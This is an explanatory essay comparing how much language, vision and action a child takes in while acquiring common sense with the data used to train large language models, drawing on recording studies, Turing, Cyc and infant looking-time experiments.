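# How long children take to acquire common sense, and what this suggests about the data machines need for general intelligence

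## The comparison between a growing child and a machine in training

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people, causes and language that adults use without instruction and expect of each other. Children acquire it over about twenty years. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have learned much of this knowledge from written text. Psychologists and AI researchers compare children with these models because children learn from far less language.

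*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, cites an earlier estimate that an English-speaking child has heard roughly 100 million words by about age twelve. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of its two 2026 models on 33 trillion tokens, each a word or part of a word (DeepSeek-AI, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4*). At three-quarters of a word per token, the model took in about 250,000 times as much language as the child. The psychologist Frank (2023) calls this difference the data gap in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*. He adds that even children who hear far less talk than others can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

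All that text has not given the models every ability a child has. *BabyVision* (2026), a benchmark of 388 questions about pictures, found models consistently weak at visual tasks that children aged three to twelve solve with little or no language, such as visual tracking and simple pattern recognition. *KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models with children aged six and seven on ten kinds of simple visual task. It links the models' difficulties to Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines find advanced reasoning easier than what small children do by instinct. Both tests date from January 2026, and developers have since released stronger models, so the results describe only the models available then.

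### What common sense includes

When a toddler pushes a cup to the edge of a table, everyone in the room expects it to fall if it goes over, and an adult reaches out before it does. If a friend leaves her keys in a drawer and someone moves them to a shelf while she is out, she will open the drawer when she comes back. To predict that, an observer has to keep track of where she believes the keys are separately from where they actually are.

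Children need a similar kind of inference to understand words for new objects. For example, a child might see a ball and an unfamiliar toy, and be asked for "the blicket". In an interview, Stanford Engineering's *The future of language learning*, Frank describes a study of this type, in which researchers watched how children deal with the uncertainty. The youngest may only look puzzled, while older ones may ask, point or guess.

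Common sense therefore combines knowledge (unsupported things fall), skill (working out what a friend believes or what a stranger's word refers to) and expectation, which shows as surprise when a cup hangs in the air. A learner can have one without the others. For example, a language model may correctly state that cups fall and still misjudge a video of one falling. Children acquire these abilities at different ages, so there is no single age at which a child comes to have common sense. The ages below are typical, and individual children differ by months in infancy and by years later on.

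| Typical age | What most children can do |
|---|---|
| Birth | Turn towards faces and prefer their mother's voice |
| 3 to 6 months | Expect a hidden object to go on existing and a solid object to block another |
| 6 to 12 months | Understand some common words, and say a first word around the first birthday |
| 18 to 24 months | Put two words together |
| 4 to 5 years | Say where a person with a mistaken belief will look, and speak in full sentences |
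| 6 to 8 years | Read simple text, and know that pouring water into a taller glass leaves the amount unchanged |
| 11 to 14 years | Reason step by step about cases that are only hypothetical |
| 16 to 20 years | Reason about as well as adults when calm, with self-control under pressure still improving |

By the age of five, a child can handle the cup, the keys and the blicket. Over the next fifteen years, the child learns more specialised things that take longer to acquire, so "twenty years" is a better estimate of the time needed for adult competence as a whole than for common sense.

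### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of its training, it learns to predict general data before developers train it for particular tasks. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that does come next. In base-two logarithms, that is one bit when *p* is a half and about ten bits when *p* is one in a thousand. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty and repeats this with more text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, since the right answer is already in the text and nobody has to label it.

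Most of a model's knowledge comes from this phase, according to *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), which describes six openly documented models from a university in Abu Dhabi. Four of the six were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, which were very different from any child's input. They were a mixture of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in several languages, and about 10 trillion of them were synthetic, meaning that software generated them for training.

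Two further kinds of training turn a text predictor into a model that answers requests. Developers can train the network to reproduce examples of good answers, or they can let it produce its own answers, score them, and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the second method meant letting the model act in a test environment, such as a search engine or a simulated user, while a verifier scored the outcome. Both methods at first used little computation compared with pretraining. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cites figures from OpenAI's early work in petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation: 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, against 4.9 for training on examples and 60 for training on scored answers. Developers have since used more computation for the scoring method.

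A model's parameters stay fixed after training, but it can still pick up a task from its prompt, the text a user gives it. GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test with no examples in the prompt and 71.2% with a few worked examples. Türkoğlu notes that the researchers who ran the test left open whether the examples taught GPT-3 anything or helped it recognise a kind of task it had already seen in pretraining. This matters for any comparison with children, because someone who counts only the examples in the prompt will conclude that the model learns from a handful, as a child does with a new game.

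### Sample efficiency and priors

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A program that gets 80% on a grammar test after 10 million words is a hundred times as sample-efficient on that test as one that needs a billion. The ratio can change with a different test or pass mark. It also depends on what counts as data, because a child who hears a million words in a month spends the same month looking at things, touching them and getting replies from people.

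Frank suspects that part of the apparent difference comes from unequal testing, since researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of support and give models complex reasoning problems. One remedy is to hold the data constant and compare the scores. The yearly BabyLM Challenge does this by having entrants train language models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million, according to its call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026).

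A learner's starting point affects its sample efficiency as much as its method does. A prior is whatever a learner brings to a task that makes some hypotheses more likely before any data arrive. In Bayes' rule,

P(*h* | *d*) ∝ P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*),

the prior is the last term, the probability of hypothesis *h* before the learner has seen data *d*. Suppose that a new word could mean any of a million equally likely things, and that each observation can at best rule out half of them. The learner needs 20 observations. If the prior has already cut the candidates to eight, three will do. The saving has a price, since a learner whose prior excludes the right answer altogether will never reach it, however much data it gets.

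The term "prior" covers what a learner has already learned as well as what is innate. A newborn's prior comes from evolution. Frank mentions two versions of this idea, one in which infants have built-in knowledge of objects and agents, and another in which the structure of the brain only helps them acquire such knowledge quickly. By the age of five, everything a child has learned so far is also part of the prior for whatever comes next. A language model begins with random parameters, so its prior at that stage lies in the design of the network and the training procedure. By the time a user types a prompt, the model's prior includes what it learned from trillions of tokens of pretraining. Much of the disagreement about whether children or machines learn from less data is about the stage at which to start counting the data.

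### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the comparison at the beginning of the field, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He asked how to program a computer to play the imitation game, in which a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. He guessed that a satisfactory player would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Working every day at that rate, they would produce about 1.1 billion digits. Turing thought a faster method was desirable.

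Turing attributed the adult mind to three things: its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that would not be called education. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that the mechanism would be simple enough to program. He assumed "as a first approximation" that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

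Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that fixes it. He was not worried that the machine would lack legs and possibly eyes, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education needs only some means of two-way communication.

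Turing also saw a limit to teaching by reward and punishment. If the teacher has no other signal, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so he wanted another channel, such as a language for giving orders. Modern training supports his point, since pretraining supplies a correction at every token, while a verdict of right or wrong on a long answer carries at most one bit.

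Developers today follow Turing's plan in giving a nearly blank network a long education, but they have dropped his idea that the education should be the size of a child's. Turing had no evidence for that idea, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. Those who still favour the plan have instead revised the nearly blank start. *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (Jarret Bencks, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2025) quotes the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, who calls a machine that grows up like a child the field's "oldest dream". Tenenbaum points out that a child is the only system known to grow reliably into full human intelligence from less. But he holds that people are intelligent from the start, first at simple things and then at harder ones, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly blank start.

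### Common sense written by hand

The rival approach was to skip childhood and write down what an adult knows. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, began doing this in 1984 with a project named Cyc. He thought a machine would need common sense before it could learn from text, and he saw no way to provide it except by hand. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) illustrates the problem with two sentences: "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". A reader needs to know about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are. Lenat expected that after about a million handwritten rules, the system would gather more by reading and learning, from the mid-1990s on.

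The rules were things that textbooks don't state. One of Lenat's examples is that nobody eats while asleep. Other rules were that you can normally see other people's noses but not their hearts, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. To find such rules, Cyc's staff searched ordinary texts for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. If a horse goes into a barn "while its head was still wet", the reader knows the head is the horse's, so Cyc needed to contain the facts that horses have heads and barns do not.

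*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) shows how Cyc reasons with such rules. In one example, the question is whether a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc's rules include that people love their children, that a loved one's achievement makes a person happy, and that happy people smile. Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling, combines the rules one pair at a time, and reaches a contradiction after about half a dozen steps. This gives a strong argument that the person is smiling, but not a proof, because every rule has exceptions.

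Cyc never achieved the learning that was promised. Liu's essay *Cyc* (April 2025) reports that there is still no evidence the system has general intelligence after 40 years, 30 million rules and 200 million dollars. Liu puts the labour at 2,000 person-years, and Turing's sixty programmers would have needed 3,000, so Cyc came fairly close to carrying out the plan that Turing had set aside as too slow. Its failure is not a clean experiment, because the company behind it was secretive and outsiders could seldom test the system. Lenat's premise has also fared badly, since language models can now handle the example of the police and the demonstrators after learning from text alone. This does not answer his later complaint that such models give no reasons one can check.

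Cyc's 30 million rules give some idea of how much there is to know. A child who learned them one at a time would have to take in about four every waking minute for twenty years. Presumably no child does this, so either children learn many rules from few experiences, or common sense is not stored as separate rules.

### What the evidence has to settle

Turing's guess that a machine's education would match a child's combines several questions, including how much data a child uses. Words are the easiest part of that data to count but perhaps not the most important, since a child takes in so much else through the senses.

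Growing up takes twenty years, but a child's brain and body are developing throughout, and some abilities may have to wait for that development whatever the child has experienced. This leaves open how much of the twenty years is learning and how much is growth that a machine could do without.

Neither figure necessarily applies to a machine. Children show that adult common sense can be learned from a child's data, but not that any known training method can do it, and a machine with a poorer prior may need far more data. A machine could, however, need less time. Turing estimated that the parts of 1950 computers ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. At that rate, twenty years of experience would pass in about a week.

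## How much experience a child takes in

Estimates of a child's experience start with the hours spent awake. Newborns are awake for about eight and a half hours a day and five-year-olds for about thirteen, according to the sleep data in *Performance and competence intertwined* (2025), a computer model of the stage when English-speaking children leave out the subjects of their sentences. These hours add up to about 16,000 by the fourth birthday and 20,600 by the fifth. Researchers have measured what a child takes in during that time as words, as signals from the eyes and as actions, and each measure gives a different result when the child is compared with a language model.

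### Recording whole days of speech

To count words, researchers often use LENA, a small recorder that a child wears in a vest pocket from morning to bedtime. Software then estimates how many words adults spoke within about ten feet of the child. *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year* points out that this count can include speech not directed at the child. In a test on 70 hours of recordings, the software and human transcribers agreed 82% of the time on what was adult speech.

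*The LENA Natural Language Study* (Gilkerson and Richards, 2008) used an early version of the device to measure how much talk young children normally hear. It collected 2,682 recordings of 12 hours each from 329 children in English-speaking homes around Denver, most of them under three. The children heard an average of 12,297 adult words a day, or a little over 1,000 an hour. The standard deviation was 6,462 words, so a child one standard deviation above the average heard about three times as much adult talk as a child one below it.

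The number of adult words did not rise as the children got older. *Mapping the early language environment using all-day recordings and automated analysis* (Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues, 2017) found the same in 3,213 recordings, apart from some change in early infancy. It is therefore reasonable to multiply one daily figure over several years, at least up to age four, when the recordings end. The Denver sample has its own bias, because the parents had answered an advertisement and mothers who had not finished high school were under-represented.

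*Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson et al., 2023) uses a much more varied sample, with more than 2,500 daylong recordings from 12 countries. Some of the children lived in cities and others in farming or foraging communities. Children who heard more adult talk produced more speech, but their mothers' education made no significant difference. The correlation doesn't show that hearing more talk makes children speak more, because talkative children also draw more talk from adults. Bergelson calls the method "coarse-grained" in Neuroscience News' *New Insights Into Early Childhood Language Learning*, because an algorithm estimates every count.

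Transcribing by hand gives higher figures than the Denver average. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) pools transcripts for 42 children and gives a figure of 1,537 words an hour from adults, with about two-thirds of the children between 900 and 2,600. The earlier home studies reviewed in *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* report averages from 972 to 2,729. A rate of 1,000 to 2,000 words an hour therefore fits most of the evidence, though the studies come mainly from Western homes.

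### Speech to the child and speech nearby

Adults say most of these words to each other. *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* (Bunce, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2024) used random clips from daylong recordings of 69 children under three, in which annotators noted whom each speaker was addressing. The children came from North America, Britain, Argentina, a Mayan community in Mexico and an island in Papua New Guinea. On average, people spoke to the child alone for 3.66 minutes an hour and to adults for 10.08 minutes. Some children heard no speech addressed to them in the sampled clips, and others heard ten minutes an hour.

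Dupoux (2016), in *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, converts minutes of speech into words by assuming that a word lasts 0.4 seconds, which makes 150 words a minute. At that speed, Bunce's averages come to about 550 words an hour spoken to the child and 1,500 spoken between adults. The total is close to 2,000, which agrees fairly well with the direct counts.

In some communities adults hardly speak to small children. *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population* (Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues, 2019) studied the Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in lowland Bolivia. It used anthropologists' general records of daily life, for which an observer sat among a few households and wrote down every half-hour what each person was doing, including whom they were talking to. Someone was talking to the baby in 18 of 1,546 observations of babies under one, which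 corresponds to 0.7 minutes an hour. The figure stayed below one minute up to the age of four. Other people present at the same time were spoken to for about four minutes an hour, as were Tsimane children aged eight to eleven.

Older observation studies put the figure for ten-month-olds at ten minutes an hour in middle-class Boston families and six among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa. The contrast with the Tsimane is real, but its size is doubtful. The older studies counted any talk within a five-second window, while the Tsimane observers noted only what was happening at one instant and left out talk to a group that included the child. Estimates from recordings also depend on what is counted. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, found that their estimate for Tsimane children quadrupled when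 they added overlapping speech, background speech and non-linguistic sounds to near and clear speech.

At 150 words a minute, a Tsimane child hears at most about 2.6 million words of one-to-one speech by the age of four, compared with 9.6 million at Bunce's average rate. Whether overheard speech should also count as part of a child's data depends on whether children learn from it. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* reports a test of 21 babies from a Mayan community in Mexico who could not yet walk and spent most of the day on their mothers' backs. Adults seldom spoke to the babies, but their eye movements showed that they recognised common nouns. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers*, a study of families in Peru, makes a case for counting the surrounding speech of other children, which LENA's adult word count leaves out. Among the Tsimane, other children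 supply about 38% of the speech addressed to children under three.

For a comparison with machines, it seems right to count all the speech a child can hear, since a language model also learns from text that nobody wrote for it. The count of speech directed at the child is still useful because it shows that children can learn with very little teaching.

### A thousand days in fifteen homes

When a child is recorded for only a few days, most of their childhood has to be estimated. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) therefore recorded nearly everything said in the main rooms of 15 American homes, with 17 infants in total, from early 2022 to May 2025. Cameras and microphones ran for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. Families could have any recording deleted, and the children may delete their own data when they turn 18.

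The project recorded about 1.18 million hours of sound and video. That is far more than the children lived through, because each home had between four and fourteen devices recording at once, some of them in empty rooms. To find the part a child experienced, Raviv and colleagues first used software to pick out minutes with movement and speech. In eight homes, they then used a model to detect the infant and kept the transcript from the room where the infant most probably was. This left between 1,460 and 6,169 hours per home in which a child was present and someone was speaking.

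Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, report that the transcripts contain between 6 and 27 million words for each of the eight children, whose speech they also used to train a word-learning model. Over 960 days, the median for these homes, that is about 6,000 to 28,000 words a day. The Denver average of 12,297 falls within this range.

The transcripts are rough. On random clips, the word error rate was 51% between the software and a human transcriber and 49% between two humans, so much of the difficulty comes from the recordings themselves, which contain faint voices and people talking over each other. The software tracked the amount of speech better than the exact words, and its word counts correlated with the human ones at 0.84. Infant detection was right in 73% of the minutes it selected, so some of the words come from conversations the child was not there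 to hear. The transcripts also leave out anything the child heard outside the home, where there were no cameras.

The dense recordings also showed that each household has its own vocabulary pattern, which a few sampled days do not capture. Pooling short recordings from many families therefore produces an average that does not match any one child's home. This matters less for estimates of total input than for experiments that train a model on "a child's input" assembled from dozens of children.

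### The sum to adulthood

No one has recorded a child all the way to adulthood, so the totals are extrapolations. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses a simple one in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. If a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour and is awake for 16 hours a day, then by the age of 18 the total is

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words.

The sum overestimates the early years, when children are awake for well under 16 hours a day, and it assumes that people keep talking at the same rate all day. At 1,537 words an hour for 12 hours a day, the total falls to 121 million. The Denver average gives 81 million. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018), which examines whether a learner who keeps forgetting could still acquire an adult vocabulary, uses two scenarios for the same 18 years, with totals of 142 million and 31.6 million words.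 The lower one assumes 600 words an hour and eight hours of attention a day.

Reading widens the range further. In the code for a 2024 chart, Frank sets a lower bound of 100,000 words a month, or 24 million by the age of 20. For the upper bound, he uses a million spoken words a month and adds 250,000 words of reading a week from the age of five. That comes to 435 million by 20, almost half of it from reading, though few children read so much.

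The BabyLM Challenge uses 100 million words as a round figure for what a child has heard by about age 13. Patel's rate would give 152 million words by that age, and the hand transcripts would give 87 million. The challenge's limit is therefore reasonable for a 13-year-old, but too small for an adult and far too large for a toddler.

The earlier ratio of 250,000 compared DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens with 100 million words. The ratio falls to about 120,000 using Patel's total for an 18-year-old, and ranges from 57,000 to about a million using Frank's bounds for a 20-year-old. For the K2-Horizon models, every ratio is a third smaller. Patel puts the training sets of the leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and at 100 trillion the ratio to his total for an 18-year-old would be about 360,000. In 2023, Frank described the gap as four or five powers of ten. On present figures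 it is nearer five, and the choice of training set changes the ratio about as much as the uncertainty over how much children hear.

### Counting what the eyes send

Words are only part of what reaches a child. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, counted the visual part in slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, to argue that text alone is a poor diet for AI. He assumed that two million nerve fibres carry signals from the eyes to the brain, one million per eye, and that each transmits 10 bytes a second. Over 16,000 waking hours, a four-year-old's brain would receive

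2,000,000 × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

or 1,150 terabytes. A terabyte is a million million bytes. LeCun compared this with a text corpus of 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each, which takes up 20 terabytes. The child comes out ahead by a factor of 57.

LeCun's number of hours agrees with the sleep data, and his number of fibres agrees with anatomy, but his rate per fibre is much too high. An essay on the web forum LessWrong, written in reply to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, redoes the calculation with measurements from 2006 by Koch and colleagues. Koch's team recorded from cells in guinea pig retinas responding to natural scenes, and estimated that a whole human retina transmits about 10 million bits a second. Divided among a million fibres, this is 10 bits a second each, whereas LeCun used 10 bytes, or 80 bits.

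The two eyes also see largely the same scene, so the essay counts them as 1.2 eyes' worth of information, a figure based on judgement rather than measurement. Finally, training sets have grown since LeCun chose his 10 trillion tokens. The table applies these changes in turn to LeCun's estimate for a four-year-old, using DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens as the current training set.

| Assumptions | Visual signal by age four | Text corpus | Ratio |
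|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's figures | 1,150 TB | 20 TB | 57 |
| 10 bits per fibre instead of 10 bytes | 144 TB | 20 TB | 7 |
| Overlap between the eyes | 86 TB | 20 TB | 4 |
| 33 trillion tokens of text | 86 TB | 66 TB | 1.3 |

After the corrections, the child's visual signal is about the same size as the text. By the age of twelve, the essay's estimate rises to about 300 terabytes, four times the size of its largest corpus, which has 40 trillion tokens. Even the corrected estimate may be too high, because the figure for the whole retina treats the fibres as roughly independent, while neighbouring cells often respond to the same patch of the scene. Byrnes adds in the comments that a fair comparison should include the pictures in the models' own training data, which would reduce the ratio further.

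### Why bytes mislead

A byte count depends on how finely someone chooses to record. *On the efficiency of human intelligence*, a 2023 blog post, assumes that each eye has 576 million pixels of 23 bits each and calculates 26 billion bits a second for the pair. The corrected version of LeCun's calculation gives 12 million bits a second for both eyes. The results differ by a factor of more than 2,000 only because the first is measured at an imaginary camera and the second at the optic nerve.

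Information is a stricter measure than the size of the recording. Like the penalty in pretraining, it is almost zero for anything the receiver can already predict. Suppose a child looks around a quiet kitchen for a minute. A video camera recording at the usual 30 frames a second would take 1,800 frames, each almost identical to the one before. The first frame would contain most of the information in the recording, and a child who has eaten breakfast in that kitchen every day could have predicted much of that too.

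The figure for text also shrinks when measured this way. A token takes up 16 bits in storage but carries only about four bits of information, if English has one bit of uncertainty per letter and a token averages four letters. At four bits per token, the ratio for a twelve-year-old in the reply to Byrnes rises from 4 to 15 in the child's favour. But the comparison is uneven, because the figure for text leaves out everything a reader could predict from the preceding passage, while the figure for vision leaves out only the redundancy the retina removes and still includes predictable sights, such as the same kitchen every morning. Leaving out predictable information from both would lower the ratio again, though nobody knows by how much.

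Even information in this strict sense can be worthless to a learner. The flicker on an untuned television is as unpredictable as a picture can be, so it carries a great deal of information, and a child can watch it for hours without learning anything. Useful information is the part of the data that reduces uncertainty about something the learner needs to know:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*).

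Here *Y* is what the learner is trying to learn, such as whether unsupported objects fall. *H*(*Y*) is the learner's uncertainty about *Y* in bits, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains after the learner has seen the data *X*. A child can learn at most one bit about the answer to a yes-or-no question, even from gigabytes of data from watching cups fall.

Repetition in a child's sensory input can help the child learn. According to the 2023 blog post, seeing the same things repeatedly shows a learner what matters, and text on the internet is also full of repetition. A child who has seen one cup from a thousand angles has learned which changes in the image don't reflect a change in the cup. The input contains little useful information relative to its size, but the child may need much of the input to extract that information.

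Converting vision into tokens does not settle the comparison either. Patel estimates that everything a person senses up to adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, at most a few per cent of what DeepSeek's model was trained on. The figures in the reply to Byrnes lead to the opposite conclusion, that the child has had far more data than the model. Blind children develop normal intelligence without any visual input, so neither total can be a good measure of what a mind requires. LeCun's calculation shows that a child's input is not small in every respect, but it cannot show how far vision makes up for the gap in language data.

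### Steps, falls and conversations

Children also produce much of their own data by acting. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), the psychologist Karen Adolph and colleagues filmed toddlers aged 12 to 19 months at play and found that they averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. At that rate, a toddler who is active for six hours a day takes about 14,000 steps and falls about 100 times.

Children practise talking on a similar scale. LENA counts a conversational turn whenever a child and an adult respond to each other within five seconds. In the Denver recordings, the daily number of turns rose from about 250 at two months to 500 at age two, then stayed roughly level. Adding up the monthly averages gives about 600,000 turns by the fourth birthday. In the same period, the child makes about 2.5 million sounds, from babble to whole sentences.

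These numbers look small next to trillions of tokens, but a child can learn much more from an action than from an observation. Simply watching events will seldom let a child rule out half of the remaining possibilities at once. Pointing at something and asking about it, or dropping a spoon to see what happens, comes closer to doing so. A toddler who falls also learns about a mistake in their own way of walking, which they could not learn from any video of other people.

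A model in pretraining has no such choice, because its text stays the same whatever it predicts. It gets similar practice later, when it acts and developers score the outcome. Steps cannot be converted into words, so a child's actions cannot simply be added to the total, but leaving them out makes the child's data look poorer than it is.

### What a child keeps

Another approach is to measure how much the child ends up knowing. The psychologists Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi did this for language in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (2019). For each part of language, they estimated how uncertain a learner is at the start and how uncertain an adult still is, and took the difference in bits.

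The researchers assumed that an English speaker knows about 50 speech sounds and 40,000 words. The sounds take 15 bits each, or 750 bits. The spoken forms of the words take about 400,000 bits, or 10 bits per word, since the sound patterns of English make many forms predictable. Knowing roughly how common each word is takes two more bits per word. For grammar, they estimated how many bits it takes to pick out the right groupings of words in typical sentences from all the possible ones, and got only about 700.

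Word meanings account for nearly all the rest. Mollica and Piantadosi treated each meaning as a point in a space with many dimensions, where similar words lie close together. Learning a word narrows its position from anywhere in the space to a region small enough to tell it from its neighbours. Each time the region halves along one dimension, the learner gains one bit. Their best guess is 300 bits per word, or 12 million bits for the vocabulary. The total is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photograph.

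Over 18 years, this amounts to 1,900 bits a day. At four bits per token, Patel's 210 million words carry about 1.1 billion bits, so a speaker's knowledge of the language is about 1% of the information in the speech they hear as a child.

The figure for meaning is the weakest part of the estimate. It makes up 96% of the total and depends on how many dimensions the space used to represent meaning has. The paper's own estimates for the whole language range from 0.8 million to 41 million bits. The method also measures learning from an assumed starting point, so a child with a better prior would need fewer bits. The 1.5 megabytes covers only language and leaves out knowledge such as what happens to a cup at the edge of a table, so common sense as a whole must take up more.

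### Low, middle and high estimates

In the table, the low and high totals for words are Frank's bounds up to age 20, and the middle totals range from the hand transcripts to Patel's sum. The ratios to text use DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens. For vision, the low figure treats the two eyes as one, the middle allows for partial overlap between them, and the high is LeCun's.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
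|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to the child alone, per hour, under four | under 1 minute | 3.7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Words heard or read by adulthood | 24 million | 120 to 210 million | 435 million |
| Words in the training set for each word the child takes in | 57,000 | 120,000 to 200,000 | 1 million |
| Visual signal by age four | 72 TB | 86 TB | 1,150 TB |
| Visual signal by age four as a multiple of the training text | 1.1 | 1.3 | 17 |
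| Knowledge of a language that an adult has stored | 0.1 MB | 1.5 MB | 5 MB |

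## What infants expect of objects and people, and how this is measured

The totals above cover whole childhoods, but parts of common sense appear within months of birth. To estimate how much experience each part requires, researchers first have to find out when it appears. Infants can't answer questions and can barely reach for things in their first few months, so most of the evidence comes from how long they look. Psychologists still disagree about how much they can infer from a long look.

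### Piaget's search task

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget inferred what infants believe from what they do. When he covered an attractive toy with a cloth, infants under about eight or nine months did not try to lift the cloth, although they could grasp both the cloth and the toy. Piaget concluded that they lacked object permanence, the belief that objects continue to exist when out of sight.

An infant might fail this task even if it knows where the toy is. The infant has to pull off the cloth in order to grasp the toy, and Piaget found in his own work on movement that infants begin to combine actions in this way only at about nine months.

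### The drawbridge experiment

*Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) tested the same belief without requiring infants to reach. It used what psychologists now call the violation-of-expectation method, in which researchers infer what infants expect from their reactions to possible and impossible events. The 21 infants were five months and 12 days old on average. Each sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage with a wooden screen hinged to its floor.

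The experiment began with habituation, which means showing an infant the same thing until it loses interest. The screen started flat on the floor, rotated 180 degrees like a drawbridge until it lay flat on the far side, and then rotated back. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds. The researchers ran trials until the infant's looking time over three trials had fallen to half of what it was over the first three, which took about seven trials.

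The experimenters then put a yellow box with red stars behind the screen. The infant could see the box until the rising screen hid it. In the possible event, the screen turned 120 degrees, reached the box, stopped and came back. In the impossible event, the screen turned the full 180 degrees, and when it came back the box was still standing in the same place. The experimenters produced the impossible event with a one-way mirror, which let them switch the infant's view to an identical stage without a box. Most infants saw each event three times, in alternation. Observers who could not see the stage watched the infants through peepholes and timed how long they looked.

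An infant who has forgotten the box sees only a moving screen. This infant should look longer at the possible event, because its shorter turn is new and the half-turn is already familiar. An infant who believes the box is still there should look longer at the impossible event. The infants looked longer at the impossible event in all three pairs of trials, whichever event came first.

To check whether the infants simply liked large movements, the researchers showed 22 other infants the same two movements with the box beside the screen, out of its path. These infants had no overall preference, though those who saw the half-turn first looked at it longer in the first pair of trials. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds expect a hidden object to stay where it is and to block another solid object. In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987)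 later found the same result at four and a half months, and at three and a half months among infants who habituated quickly.

Infants pass one test about four months before the other, and poor memory probably doesn't explain the gap. The box was out of sight for six to ten seconds at a time, and few search tasks require infants to remember a toy for longer. Baillargeon and colleagues thought that the younger infants could not yet combine the two actions. That can't be the whole explanation, because in 1997 Yuko Munakata and colleagues reported that seven-month-olds who had learned to fetch a toy by pulling a towel or pressing a button did so more often when they could see the toy than when it was hidden, though the action was the same. One way to reconcile the results is to suppose that an infant's memory of a hidden object varies in strength, and can be strong enough to affect looking but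 too weak to guide a search. If so, object permanence develops gradually over this period instead of beginning at five or eight months.

### Expectations in the first year

Researchers have used the violation-of-expectation method in thousands of studies, according to Stahl and Kibbe (2022), who defend it. In a common test of solidity, a ball rolls behind a screen towards a wall, and the screen then lifts to show the ball either against the near side of the wall or beyond it (Perez and Feigenson, 2022). Infants look longer when the ball is beyond the wall. The table lists this and other events that infants look at longer than similar events with ordinary outcomes. Most of the ages in it come from *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, a review of the method by Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024).

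| Expectation | Event that infants look at longer | Age in months |
|---|---|---|
| Solidity | A rolling ball ends up on the far side of a wall | 2.5 |
| Continuity | A toy goes behind one screen and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap | 2.5 |
| Support | A box stays in the air after a hand lets go of it | 4.5 |
| Number | A second doll joins the first behind a screen, and the screen drops to show only one | 5 |
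| Goals | A person who always reached for one toy reaches for the other | 5 to 9 |
| Containment | A tall object disappears completely inside a short container | 7.5 |
| Efficiency | A character that used to jump over a barrier still jumps after the barrier has gone | 9 |
| Fairness | A person gives two items to one puppet and none to the other | 9 |

Tests of what infants expect of people need controls, since infants may react to the wrong thing. In the test of goals, infants look equally long at both outcomes if the second toy was missing during habituation, or if the person could not see it. So they are probably not just reacting to the hand touching a different toy. They seem to expect a person to reach for the same toy again only if that person could choose between the two. In the test of fairness, the effect disappears when the puppets neither move nor talk.

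### One rule at a time

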